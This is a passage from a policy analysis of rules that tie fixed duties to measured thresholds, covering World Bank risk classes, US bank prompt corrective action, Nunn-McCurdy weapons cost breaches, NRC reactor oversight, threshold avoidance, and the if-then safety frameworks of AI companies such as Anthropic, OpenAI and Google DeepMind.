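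Management's admission also doesn't prove that category A took attention away from category B. The evaluators did not track whether staff time moved from category B to category A, and category B might have been neglected anyway. About two-thirds of project leaders thought their budgets were adequate, though many said specialists were not available when needed. Managers interviewed for the study blamed incentives more than money. One country director said nobody wanted to work on these issues, and a sector manager said staff earned promotion by running their own projects rather than helping with other people's.

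The growth of category B would have made matters worse. As cautious staff moved harmless projects up from category C, category B became a less useful guide to which projects needed a visit. A manager responsible for twenty category B projects could not tell from the label which two or three were dangerous.

The evaluators were also worried about projects approved before anyone knew exactly what the borrower would build. A rural development loan, for example, might pay for thousands of small works that villages choose later. The borrower promised to follow a set of rules when assessing each work. About a third of the projects that triggered the environmental or social policies relied on these promises. These projects got less supervision than others, even though they needed more because most of the assessment took place after approval.

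### Four risk classes since 2018

The evaluators recommended that the Bank, IFC and MIGA adopt shared, objective criteria and separate the higher and lower risks within category B. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's record of the follow-up, the three organizations soon agreed on how to define category A but were still working on categories B and C in 2013. In 2014, Bank management proposed replacing A, B and C with the current four classes: High, Substantial, Moderate and Low.

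The new framework covers investment projects begun since October 2018. Before approval, the borrower assesses the risks and agrees to a plan of environmental and social commitments. During construction, it carries out the plan and monitors the results. The Bank remains responsible for making sure the project complies, and it is supposed to watch higher-risk projects more closely.

The Bank has split its old middle category, so a risky project that would once have been in category B can now be rated Substantial and get the same outside clearance as a High one. But this clearance takes place before approval, a stage the Bank already handled fairly well. The new classes will correct the main weakness only if Substantial projects also get more attention during construction.

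The framework also covers more kinds of harm, including harm to workers and to community health and safety, which the old rules could miss even when specialists were paying close attention. In Dhaka, a Bank-financed transport project cut average travel times by about 30 percent, partly by banning bicycle rickshaws from several main roads. The ban reduced the incomes of 54,000 rickshaw pullers, many of whom were supporting poor families in the countryside. Environmental and social specialists had examined the project closely, but the rules did not require them to assess its effects on the pullers, so more supervision under the same rules might not have helped. The problem became clear only a year before the project ended, and the Bank had to use money from another project to pay for training and small loans for the pullers.

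The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), the plan for an evaluation of the new system, reports progress on staff skills and a new complaints service. According to the plan, monitoring, reporting and common risk criteria with IFC and MIGA are among the areas that still lag, and the Bank needs to shift more resources to overseeing projects throughout their lives. These are much the same weaknesses as in 2010. The plan leaves to the evaluation the question of whether the Bank now assigns staff and money according to risk. The group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* schedules the evaluation for fiscal 2026, alongside one of IFC's rules.

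By July 2024, the framework covered 1,546 projects, 593 of which had more than three years of implementation. The Bank had a system for recording the projects' risks and how well borrowers managed them, but the evaluators could not readily analyse the data in that form, so they first had to build a usable database. Almost six years after the new classes took effect, they could not simply look up whether High and Substantial projects were getting the extra supervision promised under the framework.

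## Does a fixed legal response make organizations act, or avoid the trigger?

The World Bank's framework calls for closer supervision of riskier projects but lets managers decide how much closer. Some American laws and regulators allow less discretion. When a bank's capital, a weapon's cost or a reactor's safety record crosses a threshold, a named authority must respond in a prescribed way, often by a deadline. A fixed response should make delay harder, but it also gives organizations a stronger reason to avoid being recorded as having crossed the threshold.

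### Ninety days to close a bank

In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties regulators' duties to a bank's capital. Capital, the shareholders' stake in the bank, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

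| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
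| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must also impose measures such as a sale of shares or new management |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value. Regulators also check two other ratios, and a bank that falls below any of the minimums drops to the lower category.

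As an exception to the 90-day deadline, the regulator can choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would better limit losses, but it must renew the decision every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still critically low about a year after it fell into the category, the regulator must close it unless the regulator and the FDIC both certify that the bank is viable and the bank meets several conditions, including a positive net worth.

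The 2008 financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. Almost 500 banks failed from 2008 to 2013, costing the insurance fund about $73 billion. Congress ordered a study, and CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* lists its questions, including how the system had affected the fund and whether its thresholds helped regulators deal with likely failures. GAO found in 2011 that every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed had cost the fund money, and that the losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had never gone through it.

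The regulators had mostly met the deadline. The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reported jointly in 2011 that regulators had applied the rules appropriately and closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. Losses were still heavy because a bank's reported capital falls only once the bank recognizes that borrowers won't repay, and by then the loans may have been bad for a year or more. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets on its books and $20 million of capital, exactly at the 2 percent line. If the assets turn out to be worth $850 million, the bank owes $130 million more than it has, even if the regulator closes it immediately.

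Examiners had usually seen the trouble earlier, in poor lending or weak management. They had the power to act but no fixed rule for when to use it, and GAO found that they used it inconsistently. GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers tied to unsafe banking practices. The comparison of losses can't isolate the deadline's effect, because banks that decline slowly enough to pass through the categories differ from those that collapse suddenly. But it is evidence against the claim that closing banks at 2 percent is enough to protect the fund.

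A regulator can also help a bank avoid the trigger. In May 2008, IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, was about to fall below the well-capitalized threshold, which would have restricted the brokered deposits it relied on. The Treasury's inspector general found that IndyMac's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had let the bank count an $18 million payment from its parent company as if the money had arrived before the end of March. This kept IndyMac well capitalized in its first-quarter report. The bank failed in July, costing the deposit insurance fund roughly $10 billion.

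Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized when it collapsed in March 2023, because accounting and capital rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of the calculation. Depositors saw those losses and withdrew their money before the bank crossed any capital threshold.

### What happens when a weapon costs too much

For weapons programmes, the measurement is a cost estimate, and the body that has to respond is the one that wants the weapon. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 covers the Pentagon's largest programmes. It tracks cost per unit in two ways, one counting development, procurement and construction, and the other counting only procurement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* lists the increases that count as a breach.

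| Type of breach | Above the current baseline estimate | Above the original baseline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to inform Congress. After a critical one, the Secretary of Defense has to find the root cause, and since 2009 the law has required the secretary to terminate the programme unless the Pentagon certifies in writing that it should continue. The certification is due within 60 days of the cost report to Congress. According to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), it must state that:

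- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability;
- the new cost estimates are reasonable;
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further growth.

If the programme continues, the Pentagon has to restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval, which let the programme enter its current phase.

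Programmes are rarely terminated after a breach. *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (Hastings, Houston and Joseph, 2019) gives the Pentagon's official list of breaches, with notes on programmes that ended. These notes can be used to sort the 24 critical breaches that the Congressional Research Service counts from 2007 to 2015.

| What happened | Critical breaches |
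|---|---|
| The Pentagon terminated the programme instead of certifying it | 3 |
| The Pentagon had already decided to terminate the programme, and this caused the breach | 5 |
| The Pentagon had already decided to end procurement, and this caused the breach | 1 |
| The list records no termination | 15 |

In the six cases in the middle two rows, the decision to stop came first and the breach was a side effect. When the Pentagon cancels most of an order, it spreads the development money it has already spent over fewer units, so the cost per unit jumps. Counting cancelled programmes with breaches would therefore make the law look much stronger than it is.

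Only three breaches fit the intended order of events, and one of those is disputed. According to the official list, the Pentagon terminated the VH-71 presidential helicopter rather than certify it, but GAO thought it unclear whether the breach had led to that decision. Over the longer period from 1997 to 2018, Hastings and colleagues count 42 programmes with at least one critical breach and list four of them as terminated instead of certified.

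The presumption of termination changed the default, but the same people still decide. A secretary who wants a weapon can call it essential to national security, and few officials would have proposed one they thought inessential. Continuing can also be the right decision, because money already spent can't be recovered. A programme 30 percent over budget may still be worth finishing if the remaining cost is less than the weapon is worth. The law sensibly makes the Pentagon compare the programme with alternatives at that point, but the high rate of certification can't show whether officials took the comparison seriously.

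### The Sentinel decision

The Sentinel is a planned nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III. In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the programme had a critical breach. In July, William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, certified that it met all five conditions. The Department of Defense estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the September 2020 estimate. It attributed most of the increase to the launch facilities and the work of converting them.

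Representative John Garamendi regretted that the review hadn't considered whether the United States needs to keep its land-based missiles at current levels, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The certification depends on whether anything cheaper would meet the military's existing requirement. If that requirement calls for land-based missiles, the outcome is nearly settled in advance.

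The breach still led LaPlante to withdraw the programme's approval for engineering development and order a restructuring. The programme also lost its cost and schedule baselines, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the Air Force expected to finish the restructuring and obtain a new approval by the end of the year, with the first missiles ready in the early 2030s instead of 2029. On 5 December, an official said the new approval was near, according to Defense Daily's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (2026).

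The law forced a decision within six months, but the repairs it required have taken more than two years, and the programme continued in the meantime. It's unclear whether the new plan will hold costs down, and the record of repeat breaches isn't encouraging. Of the 47 programmes that GAO found in breach from 1997 to 2009, 18 had breached more than once. One of them, a satellite system called Space Based Infrared System High, had breached four times.

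### What unit cost misses

A fixed formula can also give false alarms. The Army cut its planned order of Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer. The programme's total cost fell by 36 percent, but its unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent, which counted as a critical breach. In 2012, Congress created an exception for such cases. The Pentagon doesn't have to withdraw a programme's approval if the change in quantity explains nearly all the cost growth and didn't itself result from rising costs, delays or technical problems.

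Someone needs to check claims to that exception, because programmes have a motive to blame changes in quantity. The Pentagon's cost report attributed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach to the Navy's cut from ten ships to three, not to poor performance. The root-cause analysis added that the programme had tried to include ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. The Apache Block III helicopter programme attributed its breach to 56 extra aircraft, but the Pentagon's independent cost office estimated that the programme would have had a critical breach even without them.

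The formula also misses some problems. GAO applied the same percentages to research and development costs alone and found that nine programmes that had never breached would have crossed the critical line. Development costs don't depend on how many units the Pentagon buys, and they rise earlier, so they might have given Congress more warning. The weapon is often already in production when its unit cost crosses the line, as it was in 20 of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015.

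Senator John Tower objected in 1981 that the first version of the law was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Reporting has since slowed. In 1983, certification could take up to 97 days from the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016, it could take 195 days, or longer when the annual budget delayed the cost report.

Breaches have become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Hastings and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in critical breaches after 2006 and concluded that the Pentagon was getting better at preventing them. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and earlier cancellation of troubled ones could also explain the fall.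 The Congressional Research Service says few analysts credit the act.

### Colour codes for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies less on figures from the organizations it regulates. It stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and since 2000 it has given each significant inspection finding a colour. For problems that could damage the reactor core, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly probability of such damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red more than that. The NRC also colours performance indicators that the plants report themselves. For example, one indicator turns white after more than three sudden unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation.

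The action matrix converts the colours into a response. It has five columns, and the worse a plant's results, the further right it goes.

| Column | What usually puts a reactor there | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | The standard inspections that every plant gets |
| 2 | One or two white results in one area of safety | An extra inspection of what caused the problem and how the plant fixed it |
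| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in one area | A broader inspection, which also looks for the same problem elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist or spread | A large inspection by a team that examines the whole plant, including its safety culture |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

Most reactors are in column 1. A plant that moves to a higher-numbered column has to show inspectors that it has dealt with the causes before it can return. It also pays for the extra inspections by the hour.

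In March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One dropped a generator part weighing over 500 tons, which killed one of them and damaged equipment that the plant needed for safety. The NRC finalized a yellow finding in June 2014 and issued another for poor flood protection in January 2015. Both reactors moved to column 4 that March, almost two years after the accident, and stayed there until June 2018. The matrix fixed the NRC's response to the findings, but not how quickly the NRC reached them. Plants can contest a proposed colour, and they have good reason to, because a white finding costs them far more than a green one.

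The NRC can depart from the matrix, but only if its top staff official approves, and it reports each departure to the commissioners. It has usually done this a few times a year at most. Some of the best-known departures made oversight stricter. From 2004, the agency watched the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey more closely than their colours required because it was worried that staff there were reluctant to raise safety concerns. From 2005, it did the same at Indian Point in New York, which had problems with its emergency sirens and a leak of contaminated water.

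This regime links classification to response more closely than the other two, but its weakness is measurement. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and the matrix had required only the standard inspections. Measurement also varied by region. In 2013, GAO reported that the NRC's western region had issued more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as its southeastern region. Western plants may have been worse, but a gap that large probably means inspectors in different regions were applying different standards.

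The NRC has also changed its own thresholds. In 2015, it raised the number of white results that put a plant in column 3 from two to three. In May 2025, an executive order required the NRC to revise the oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens, and set a November 2026 deadline for the rule changes it required. If the NRC cuts its standard inspections, inspectors will find fewer problems, and more plants may stay in column 1 without being any safer. Plants that are already safe would benefit, because their staff could spend less time on inspections and more on maintenance.

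### How researchers detect clustering below a line

An organization that wants to avoid a trigger can stay just below the threshold. If many do, there will be too many of them right below the line and too few right above it. Economists call this bunching and measure it in steps. They count organizations by size, leave out the sizes close to the line, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve predicts how many organizations there would be near the line if it didn't exist. The excess is then

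excess = (observed number − predicted number) ÷ predicted number

Suppose the curve predicts 800 firms with 46 to 49 employees and 700 with 50 to 53, but researchers count 1,000 and 500. That is 200 more firms than predicted just below the 50-employee threshold, an excess of 25 percent, and 200 fewer just above it. The match suggests that the missing firms kept themselves below 50 employees.

The method assumes that the numbers would change smoothly across the threshold if the rule didn't exist. They may not, since people like to report round numbers and a second rule may use the same threshold. Researchers can test this by checking whether the cluster moves when a government moves the threshold, or whether it is absent in a country without the rule.

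Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. They combined this pattern with a model in which more productive managers run larger firms, and estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages can't easily fall, and at 1.3 percent if they can. The bulge is visible in the raw counts of firms, but the estimates of economic loss depend heavily on the model.

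However, a firm in the bulge that reports 49 employees may have turned down an applicant to stay below the threshold, or it may employ 52. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010) compared two French data sources and found much weaker clustering in payroll records than in the tax returns on which firms state their own size. Much of the avoidance may therefore have been misreporting. This affects estimates of the cost, because a false headcount deprives workers of their rights but doesn't stop the firm from growing.

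American banks faced similar thresholds after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. At $10 billion of assets, a bank came under the federal consumer protection agency and lost some of its income from debit card fees. At $50 billion, it faced stricter capital planning and other requirements, until Congress raised that threshold in 2018. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao (2023) found that banks bunched below these thresholds, and used the size of the distortion to estimate what the rules cost. Their estimate was substantial, but much lower than the banks' own, because banks would have done more to stay below the thresholds if the rules had cost as much as they said.

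These studies suggest that organizations are more likely to avoid a threshold when a small change in size brings a large change in duties and when they control the number being measured. A bank can sell some loans in December to end the year at $9.9 billion. A nuclear plant can't easily adjust the risk that an inspector calculates, though it can dispute the calculation.

### Moving the baseline and splitting the project

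Weapons programmes could avoid the trigger by revising their cost baseline, which was easier than keeping costs below the threshold. Until 2006, the law compared a programme's cost only with its current baseline, which the Pentagon could revise. A programme 40 percent over its estimate could adopt a new estimate and reset its recorded overrun to zero. Congress then added the original baseline as a second standard, which the Pentagon can revise only after a critical breach.

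The rule changed but the programmes did not, so the next cost reports give an idea of how much growth revisions had hidden. Eleven programmes without an earlier breach had to declare a significant one. The law also let 25 others reset their original baselines to their current ones without declaring a critical breach. The total of 36 matches the Congressional Research Service's count of programmes over one of the thresholds in those reports. Some earlier revisions were not evasions, since the Pentagon also set new baselines when a programme entered a new phase. But they too made it harder for members of Congress to find out how much a weapon's cost had grown. AI companies that write their own capability thresholds can also revise them.

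Programmes still have other ways to avoid a breach. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report in which the manager of the Marine Corps AH-1Z helicopter programme said it had cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". Smaller orders usually raise unit cost, so this can work only if the cancelled aircraft cost more than the average. The cut also meant that Congress did not receive the warning a breach would have triggered.

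The Joint Staff, the military's central planning staff, has tried to make early action more attractive than avoidance. It reviews some programmes when their cost reaches 10 percent above the current baseline or 25 percent above the original one, before they reach either legal threshold. GAO reported in 2011 that officials thought this could prevent critical breaches but that it was too early to tell. A review at 10 percent can lead to a cheaper design, but it can also give managers time to find a way to avoid a recorded breach.

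Developers can avoid an environmental assessment by splitting a project into parts that are each too small to need one. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had exempted projects such as peat extraction and forest planting below certain sizes without considering their combined effect. No peat extraction project had been assessed, although industrial digging was steadily destroying bogs of conservation value. The court held that developers must not be able to get around the law by splitting projects.

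Evidence on splitting is weaker than evidence on clustering. A split project appears in the records as several ordinary small ones, so to detect it researchers have to know who owns neighbouring sites and when each was proposed. The World Bank's survey on avoiding category A couldn't distinguish splitting from real reductions in harm. The evidence of clustering is clearer for solar farms in England. Those above 50 megawatts needed permission from the national government instead of the local council, and the government concluded that many developers were capping their projects just below that size. This lost the country some solar capacity. The government raised the limit to 100 megawatts at the end of 2025.

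### What made authorities act

Deadlines worked when the law also limited officials' options. Bank regulators had to close the bank or justify an alternative to a second agency every 90 days, and they mostly closed it. The Pentagon could meet its deadline by certifying the programme, which is much easier than ending one that has contractors and supporters in Congress. But the bank deadline can also force a sale when buyers are scarce and close a bank that might have recovered. In the 1980s, regulators had waited because they hoped banks would recover.

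Naming the person who must act helps only if that person can act without giving up too much. LaPlante signed the Sentinel certification, so it is clear who decided, but refusing would have meant giving up a missile the Pentagon wanted. NRC managers give up very little when they send more inspectors, and the plant pays for them. This probably explains much of why the NRC follows its matrix so closely. It also makes the NRC's record weak evidence that an authority would carry out a more painful duty, such as closing a plant.

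Measurement by people outside the programme or company caught errors that insiders had an interest in missing. In September 2010, the Pentagon reported a significant breach in a programme to destroy chemical weapons. Its independent cost office examined the figures and found the breach was critical. Such checks require permanent expert staff, and even the NRC's resident inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse. Banks' capital ratios take less work to collect because they come from the banks' own books, but they fall late for the same reason.

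A rule with few exceptions is harder to evade, but it catches more harmless cases. Before 2012, a sensible cut in the order for artillery shells triggered the same duties as a failing design. The exception for quantity changes fixed this, but it also gave every troubled programme an explanation to try. Tighter rules also give organizations more reason to avoid the trigger. A series of smaller steps, as in the bank categories and the reactor columns, should weaken that motive because crossing any one line has milder consequences. Yet IndyMac's regulator backdated a payment to keep the bank above the first line. The only immediate penalty for falling below it was a restriction on one kind of deposit, but the bank depended on those deposits.

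## What have AI companies promised to do when a model crosses a threshold?

Under AI companies' promises, a finding about a model is supposed to trigger a particular duty, much as reaching a certain capital ratio means a bank must close. American law and bank regulators set those ratios, and the bank can't change them, but AI companies write their own thresholds, choose what should happen at each one, and can rewrite both.

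### If-then commitments

A developer that makes an if-then commitment promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of promise in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

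Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons. The threshold is crossed when the model could coach malicious people so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so safeguards against misuse do little if the weights are stolen. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when tests show that the capability is close.

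Nobody can test for this ability directly, because that would mean asking novices to build and release the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing their success. Developers use substitutes, such as having novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more often, asking the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a project, so a good score, as Anthropic found, doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. Some companies therefore required safeguards once tests suggested that a model was close to having the ability.

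Karnofsky thought the format could appeal both to people who expected dangerous models soon and to people who doubted they would ever arrive, since the doubters would expect to do little more than testing. For the same reason, the promises were easy to make in 2023 and 2024, when most of the work they might require was still in the future.

### From Anthropic to Seoul

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies committed to publishing similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them if it finds the promise too burdensome.

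The early policies differed in how firmly they committed companies to a specific response when a model reached a given capability. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower. Anthropic promised to pause as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Google DeepMind did not specify which safeguards went with which capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it free to continue.

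### Three frameworks side by side

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework that September. The table compares both frameworks with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
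| Subjects of the thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (High and Critical levels in each) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |
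| What follows | The company's own plans, plus stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry | Safeguards that the company judges sufficient | Recommended security levels and a written safety case |
| When the duty applies | Mainly while a model is in use, inside or outside the company | Before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Before release, and before large-scale internal use for advanced research abilities |
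| What would stop work | Two situations that depend on competitors | A Critical model, until OpenAI has set a standard for its safeguards | An inadequate safety case blocks release |

OpenAI has the firmest rule about stopping. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough, and it had not yet worked them out when it published the framework. Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. In 2025 it extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research. This closes a gap, because a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it.

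At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Pentagon officials also certify their own weapons programmes, but Congress chose the percentages that count as a breach.

### Nine other companies

METR's 2025 comparison also covers Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Most of the twelve companies name capability thresholds, promise to protect model weights and restrict misuse, and describe some conditions for halting release or development.

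The thresholds measure different things. Magic, a small coding company, promised to begin full testing for dangerous abilities once a model scored 50 percent on a public programming benchmark. In 2025 xAI set a limit on dishonesty that required a model to lie less than half the time on a particular test. Outsiders can check numbers like these by running the test themselves, but a precise number can still be a poor guide to danger, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have met xAI's limit.

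Meta's 2025 framework relied on judgement. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if the company couldn't reduce the risk. A model wouldn't meet that threshold if a rival had already released one that gives the same help, so the threshold rises as competitors become less careful.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Almost no company had given a number for how much risk it would tolerate, or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

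These scores measure AI companies against industries that had decades to develop their methods. But the missing items are the most important ones for an if-then commitment. Unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate or when it will pause, nobody can show that it should have stopped.

### Words that leave room

EcoHealth and NIH argued about what "immediately" meant only after a result had probably crossed the limit. AI frameworks also contain many words that are open to interpretation. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model helps "significantly".

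More precise wording can help, but it may also move the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help skilled teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May, the company changed this to models that could replace scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, in developing weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. The new version includes less harmful weapons but requires a more capable model, so it isn't obvious which threshold a model would reach first.

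The promised safeguards are as hard to define as the capabilities. Companies promise "adequate" or "sufficient" protection, or a "strong argument" that risk is low. An engineer can calculate whether a shutdown valve meets SIL 2, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Anthropic says it moved away from detailed lists of future controls because it found them too rigid, which is a reasonable concern when methods change every few months. But someone has to judge whether an argument is strong enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

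Several companies also reserve the right to adjust their precautions based on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has said its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

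The reasoning behind such clauses is that a company adds little danger when equally dangerous models are already available. That can be true of each company even when their combined risk is large. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its share small, but together they add about five points.

Finally, companies can amend the policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Some amendments came soon after the company had difficulty complying. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before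 its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards against model theft and misuse for weapons, it narrowed the range of insiders those safeguards had to stop.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said that quarterly deadlines had led to rushed tests, and that the weapons risk came mainly from users bypassing its safeguards rather than from employees stealing weights. These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic's public log makes its changes much easier to follow than the Pentagon's old revisions to its cost baselines. But a company's commitment is weaker than it seems if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

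### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

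The commitment had an exception. A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Pausing remained the default unless Anthropic invoked this exception.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, reversed this. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest at the threshold for automated research, where AI greatly speeds up AI development.

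| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders | Complete ambitious security research, and become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes | A strong argument that no user or thief, even with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
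| Misuse by insiders | Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats | A strong argument that the models would not significantly help even employees with the most access to cause a catastrophe |
| Harmful behaviour by the models | Systematically assess how the models behave | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

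Anthropic's policy separates the work the company plans to do from the results it recommends that the industry achieve. The company could finish everything in its plan and still be unable to make any of the three arguments. Bromley and Powell would call this a gap between means and ends.

Anthropic's commitments changed less for the lower weapons threshold. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what others do, and it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry.

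### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to the policy still requires the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
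- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In a close race with one careless competitor, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Many people worry most about this situation, and it is also where a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Uncertainty also makes a required delay less likely, because both duties depend on strong or clear evidence about other companies' private work. Bank law reverses this burden by requiring a regulator that wants to keep a failing bank open to document why.

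If a competitor develops a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. On 30 November 2026, it postponed its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Neither of the two situations above appears to have required this delay, so it shows that Anthropic can choose to wait without a binding rule, but not that it would do so when waiting has greater downsides.

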